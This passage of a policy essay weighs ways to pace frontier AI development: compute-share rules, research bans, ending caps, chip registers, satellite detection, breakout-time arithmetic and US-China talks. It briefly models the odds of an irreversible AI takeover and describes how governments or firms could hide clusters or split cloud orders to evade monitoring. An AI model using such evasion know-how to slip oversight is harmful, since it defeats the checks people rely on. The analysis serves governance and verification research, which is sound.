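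*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes limits based on shares of a company's compute instead of absolute amounts. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wrote the proposal a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to pace AI development.

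If companies must publish their work, regulators don't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some exceptions, and raise the share once the rules worked.

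The group modelled these minimums from the point when AI has fully automated software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It assumed that safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In its model, companies gain most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the group thinks extra time is more useful later, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research.

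The longer a fixed cap lasts, the larger the jump when it is lifted, because the company keeps buying chips while the cap stays the same. A limit set as a share of the company's compute grows as the company buys more chips. If the company would otherwise spend half its compute on capabilities research, ending a 5% limit would multiply the compute used for that research tenfold, whether the limit had lasted one year or four.

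Companies could still accumulate data under the proposal. They would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, but logs of customers' use would remain valuable after the rule ended unless companies had to delete them. AI Futures Project sees a similar problem with its simplest option, a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers, because companies might generate training data in advance and save it for after the pause.

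Another of the group's options would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train models of any size, so the rule would not hold back any chips. Instead, better research assistance would accumulate, but never more than nine months' worth. Lifting the rule today would probably change little, but it could matter a great deal once AI does most of the research. Compared with the minimum shares, the lag allows faster progress while AI is weaker and slows it more when AI is stronger. The public would also have new models before developers could use them to build the next ones. To enforce the rule, auditors would need to see what companies' models were doing.

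| Limit | Chips | Algorithms | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs only | Grow | Grow, except for gains that need larger runs | Grows |
| Total research compute, with a tax | Grow | Grow more slowly | Synthetic data grows more slowly |
| 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | Grow, paid for by customers | Grow more slowly, partly in public | Customer logs grow unless companies delete them |
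| Nine-month lag on models used in research | Grow and go into training | Grow more slowly once AI does much of the research | Grows |
| 10²⁴ FLOP ban with limits on research and chip production | Grow slowly | Nearly stop, if enforcement works | Logs from older models grow |

### Restricting research itself

The MIRI draft goes furthest because Scher and colleagues think that limiting compute alone would fail. As methods improved, consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. Some advances also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An approach unlike today's methods might need too little compute for a FLOP limit to cover it.

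Barnett's findings support part of this argument, since about half of the methods he studied would have been possible on eight H100s and the draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen unmonitored.

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. An international body would decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit, and could revise those decisions later. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Developers training models with more than 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

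Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would deprive the world of useful AI, cause losses in industry and financial markets, and give governments a reason to track researchers. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts never settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. Scher and colleagues respond to the worry about authoritarian government by arguing that a race to superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in fewer than ten people. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon.

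A ban could also slow the safety research that is supposed to make lifting it possible. Critics who prefer a slow, supervised advance argue that safety researchers need money, compute and capable models to study, as well as time. AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to separate safety work from capabilities work, which suggests that a ban would restrict some safety work too. The MIRI draft lets the international body exempt safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues doubt that capable AI would solve the safety problem quickly, since early systems may be unable to do the work or too untrustworthy to be given it. Neither side has evidence that would settle the dispute.

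felipecalerof objects to the cost. He thinks that stopping improvements in hardware and algorithms would take very heavy enforcement, including limits on what academics and start-ups may study, and he prefers to restrict the compute that companies use for research.

A research ban might also store up a jump. When it ended, researchers could quickly make the easy discoveries it had prevented, perhaps with the help of better chips. But many researchers would have moved to other work by then, and a ban lasting decades would outlast most careers. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

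### How a cap ends

A fixed end date is the simplest rule and probably the worst for avoiding a jump. Developers would know when to have their chips, data and model designs ready, and would all start their large runs at about the same time. The cap would also end on that date whether or not anyone had made AI safer in the meantime.

Raising a cap gradually spreads out the release. Suppose a cap fixed for two years has left a 25-fold gap between what developers are allowed to train and what they could train, and hardware then grows 2.5-fold a year. If the cap rises fivefold a year, effective compute grows at its ordinary 15-fold pace and the gap closes in about 4.6 years. If the cap rises tenfold a year, the gap closes in 2.3 years and progress is about a quarter faster than usual. Either way, the government has to enforce the rising cap for longer than the two years it was fixed.

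felipecalerof would plan a rising path in advance and let officials override it as evidence came in. He also suggests keeping a slowly rising cap until progress runs into natural limits, such as the delay in moving data across very large clusters. The stored-up capability would then dissolve instead of being released. This works only if such limits exist at a level of capability that people can live with, which nobody knows.

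Both international drafts set conditions for lifting the cap. Under Miotti's treaty, an international agency may lift the ban if it obtains "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions including a safety field with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The United States and China could each veto a higher limit.

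Critics who favour supervised progress say this is not an exit plan, because the MIRI draft does little to bring about the conditions it sets. Defenders reply that the draft creates a body that can change the rules and could approve development once someone presents a credible safety case. They think a more detailed plan would be guesswork now, and that a body able to halt AI could also restart it slowly. The critics answer that such a body would then be running the supervised advance they wanted from the start, after losing time for safety research.

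The defenders are right that the body could plan a gradual restart, but they don't address a collapse before the conditions are met. If a halt of decades ended in a jump, a collapse seems the more likely cause. One critic reports that such regimes often broke down in war games. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might fail because a country stayed outside it or a member ran a secret project. Leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the agreement and race to finish first.

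If an international deal to limit AI compute collapsed, the danger would depend on what had happened to the chips. The AI Futures Project calls compute that a deal keeps away from AI development "dry tinder", because it could feed very fast progress once the deal dissolved. In an earlier plan, the group proposed "mutually assured compute destruction"; judging by the name, each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them, which might leave a country that broke the agreement needing a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips under monitoring so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes the halt easier to accept but a collapse more dangerous.

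AI Futures Project also proposes a limit that needs no separate step to lift it. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company's work causes a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, three companies could each run a risk of about 1% a month. Over about 17 months, that adds up to a 40% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, compared with 75% at full speed. Companies could move faster whenever they showed that their work was safe, so the limit would not hold back capabilities supported by a good safety case. The weakness is that the limit depends entirely on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them to find low risks.

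A cap in the United States alone would probably end because China was catching up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Such a cap would be too short to store up much, but American companies would release whatever they had stored when they had the strongest reason to rush.

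## Making limits hold across borders

A cap that restrains some leading developers but not others may only move the jump to another country. A cap that every country has signed may do the same if one of them can train in secret. To prevent this, governments need to bring the main developers under the limit, know where the chips are, and detect a large training run before it finishes. Covering the main developers is the smaller problem for now, because the United States and China together had about 90% of the computing power sampled in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

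Finding the chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips, finding chips already at hidden sites, and policing known sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because better methods will let ever smaller clusters train dangerous models. Existing proposals for international agreements cover policing known sites in more detail than finding hidden ones.

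### Tracking, registers and inspections

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count every chip and follow it to a data centre. A buyer can defeat this by lying about who the chips are for, as Huawei apparently did when it got nearly 3 million TSMC processors through a front company. Inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count the chips SMIC makes for Huawei. Secret factories are a smaller worry, since Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to hide today.

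For chips already sold, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that records who holds each chip after every transfer. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Some of those are probably smuggled chips, which leave no formal sales records.

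Future chips could also include a way to verify their location. A trusted server would send a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Barnett wants these checks to be impossible to turn off, so that a chip that fails them stops working. Most chips already in use lack this feature, and a government with enough skill might tamper with it in chips that have it. The checks also wouldn't show what a chip is computing.

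Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also limited, because a data centre's steady demand resembles that of a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government tried to hide them, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

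Cloud companies can see how many chips each customer rents, so they can report anyone renting enough for a large training run. A customer can avoid being reported by splitting its orders between providers or renting through resellers and shell companies. Anthropic's allegation that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests how far a determined customer might go. To notice split orders or disguised customers, providers would have to compare their records, and they have commercial reasons not to.

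Consolidation means moving chips into a limited number of monitored data centres. Barnett would begin by limiting how many chips small buyers can buy directly and encouraging them to rent instead. Inspectors could install cameras and measure power use and network traffic. The traffic could help them identify training, which usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step, while serving customers mostly consists of separate jobs. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job and check that the results matched.

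An operator could still try to disguise a forbidden run as permitted work, and nobody has shown that current monitoring methods would withstand a government's efforts to fool them. If doubts remained, the operator could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but that would stop all the work those chips were doing.

Governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, but Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also suggests interviewing researchers. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a secret programme that recruited several of them might attract attention even if its building did not.

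### Breakout time

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need, after deciding to cheat, to produce enough material for one bomb. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. American officials estimated that this raised the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The deal only had to make cheating slow enough for inspectors to notice and governments to respond.

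For AI, the calculation is

breakout time = FLOP still needed / (number of chips × FLOP per chip per day)

A limit holds if a hidden cluster would take longer to train a dangerous model than governments would take to detect and stop it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need 289 days to reach that level. If intelligence agencies need six months to find the site and governments need another three to close it, they would stop the run about three weeks before it finished. If finding and closing a site takes nine months, they could stop a cluster of up to about 10,700 H100s in time, which is close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

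| Size of hidden cluster | What is visible from above | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A container with no noticeable cooling | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on a supermarket | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large chillers | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 H100s | The same equipment on a much larger scale | 3 days | 1 month |

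That margin would not last. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. The largest tolerable cluster would then be about 1,100 H100s, which satellites would probably miss. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve all the times in the table.

A cheater could also start from a permitted model. If the rules allowed models of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the 10,000 H100s could continue training one and reach the dangerous level in only 58 days. The permitted level therefore has to be well below the dangerous one. Some advocates of a pause want a breakout time of two to three years. They argue that AI speeds up AI research, so a breakout estimated to take three years could take only one.

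A government could instead expel the inspectors and use chips it had already declared. The largest data centre of November 2026, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, could in principle perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. A real training run would take longer because some steps have to wait for others to finish, but it might still take only weeks. Other governments would notice but would have little time to act. Iran's breakout time grew because it gave up equipment, whereas an agreement that lets countries keep running existing models on their chips leaves the equipment in place. Barnett concludes that such an agreement needs a credible threat of punishment, which in extreme cases could mean military force.

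Iran's nuclear program after the deal is a warning about stored-up capability. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, using better centrifuges and going beyond the level the deal allowed. Within about five years, American officials put the breakout time at a few weeks or less. That was shorter than before the deal, although Iran might have reached that point sooner without the deal.

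### Acting alone, with allies or with China

The United States could limit its own companies without foreign inspections. Its auditors would need access only to a few American firms, and most of the world's AI compute is on its territory. China would be free to continue, which is the usual objection.

AI Futures Project replies that slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to copy or steal. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to close it if American companies stopped. These estimates imply that Chinese progress would slow to between a third and two thirds of its present speed, which is a large effect to assume when nobody has measured how much distillation helps. If Chinese laboratories kept their present pace, they would catch up in four to eight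 months.

The effect would probably be weakest at first, since Chinese laboratories could still distil existing American models. It would matter more once they caught up, because they would then have nobody to copy and far fewer chips than the Americans for finding new methods themselves. This makes AI Futures Project's argument more convincing about China overtaking the United States than about China catching up.

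Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AI Futures Project answers that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign government's hackers. If they race ahead, China may get the results soon afterwards. Slowing down could therefore leave them with a larger lead, but only if they improve their security in the meantime.

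Even AI Futures Project expects a slowdown by the US alone to last no more than about a year. A slowdown shorter than the US lead over China shouldn't put China ahead, as long as American companies can return to their old pace.

An alliance that included Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could track nearly all new chips made outside China. But it could not inspect Chinese data centres, so its members couldn't safely set a cap much below what Chinese laboratories could train. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend chips could in theory repeat Grok 4's training run in three months. If the software became good enough and the allies had capped their own runs below that size, the world's largest training run could be Chinese. Controlling the supply of chips would limit how quickly Chinese runs could grow past the allies' cap.

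An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's compute, and AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could last for years and perhaps decades. This arrangement is also the hardest to check, because each government would have to convince the other that it was not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether the tools could work technically, but not how two rivals would verify each other's enforcement. If more countries became important AI developers, the two governments could no longer settle the matter between themselves and their allies.

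### The US-China dialogue of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Officials from the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, although some press reports described the 2026 talks as their first AI dialogue. A few days after the September talks, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to the White House's account reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

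Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

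None of this limits compute. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention AI chips. The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

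By early December there seemed to be no public report of a further round of the dialogue. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that the leaders would meet again within days. Barnett proposes that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. The exchanges on testing could lead to such disclosures, but the published agenda doesn't include them.

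### Stockpiles and export controls

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capacity. Chinese companies stockpiled chips ahead of export controls. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 10,000 chips in the breakout example would cost around $310 million, a small sum for a major government. Under an agreement that also restricted chip production, a hidden stock would keep its value for years because nobody else could buy much better chips.

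Negotiations could thus create the regional overhang they are meant to prevent. The best remedy is probably to start counting chips early. Once inspectors track all new chips, hidden capacity can come only from chips made before tracking began, so each year of delay adds to the number that might be missing. Barnett wants governments to identify stockpiles and require companies to report their hardware now, partly because nobody will know in advance when too many chips have gone missing.

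Export controls could make a later agreement easier or harder, depending on what they restrict. Barnett favours controls on chipmaking equipment because they limit the number of factories, and a country without an advanced factory has no advanced chip production that inspectors could miss. Controls on the chips themselves keep more chips in American data centres, but they also encourage smuggling, which removes chips from the records that a register would need.

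Controls on renting chips may make verification harder. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A rented chip in Malaysia has a commercial operator who knows something about the customer, and inspectors might get access without asking Beijing. If the November rule pushes that work onto Huawei chips in China, outsiders will see less of it. The rule may still be worth having as a way to slow Chinese laboratories, but it conflicts with Barnett's advice to promote renting.

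Trump acknowledged in November that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to supply them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A separate Chinese supply chain, which Beijing seems to want in any case, would weaken any plan to track chips through TSMC and ASML. Inspection would still be possible, since China also has few advanced factories, but inspectors would need Beijing's consent, whereas they could once have relied on China's foreign suppliers.

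Export controls have visibly damaged trust. China's Commerce Ministry said that the November restrictions broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, though on 24 November it extended its pause on mineral export curbs. A chip shortage might make Beijing more willing to accept a cap that also bound American companies. But a cap that froze each country's chip holdings would make the American advantage permanent, giving Beijing strong reason to refuse it or cheat.
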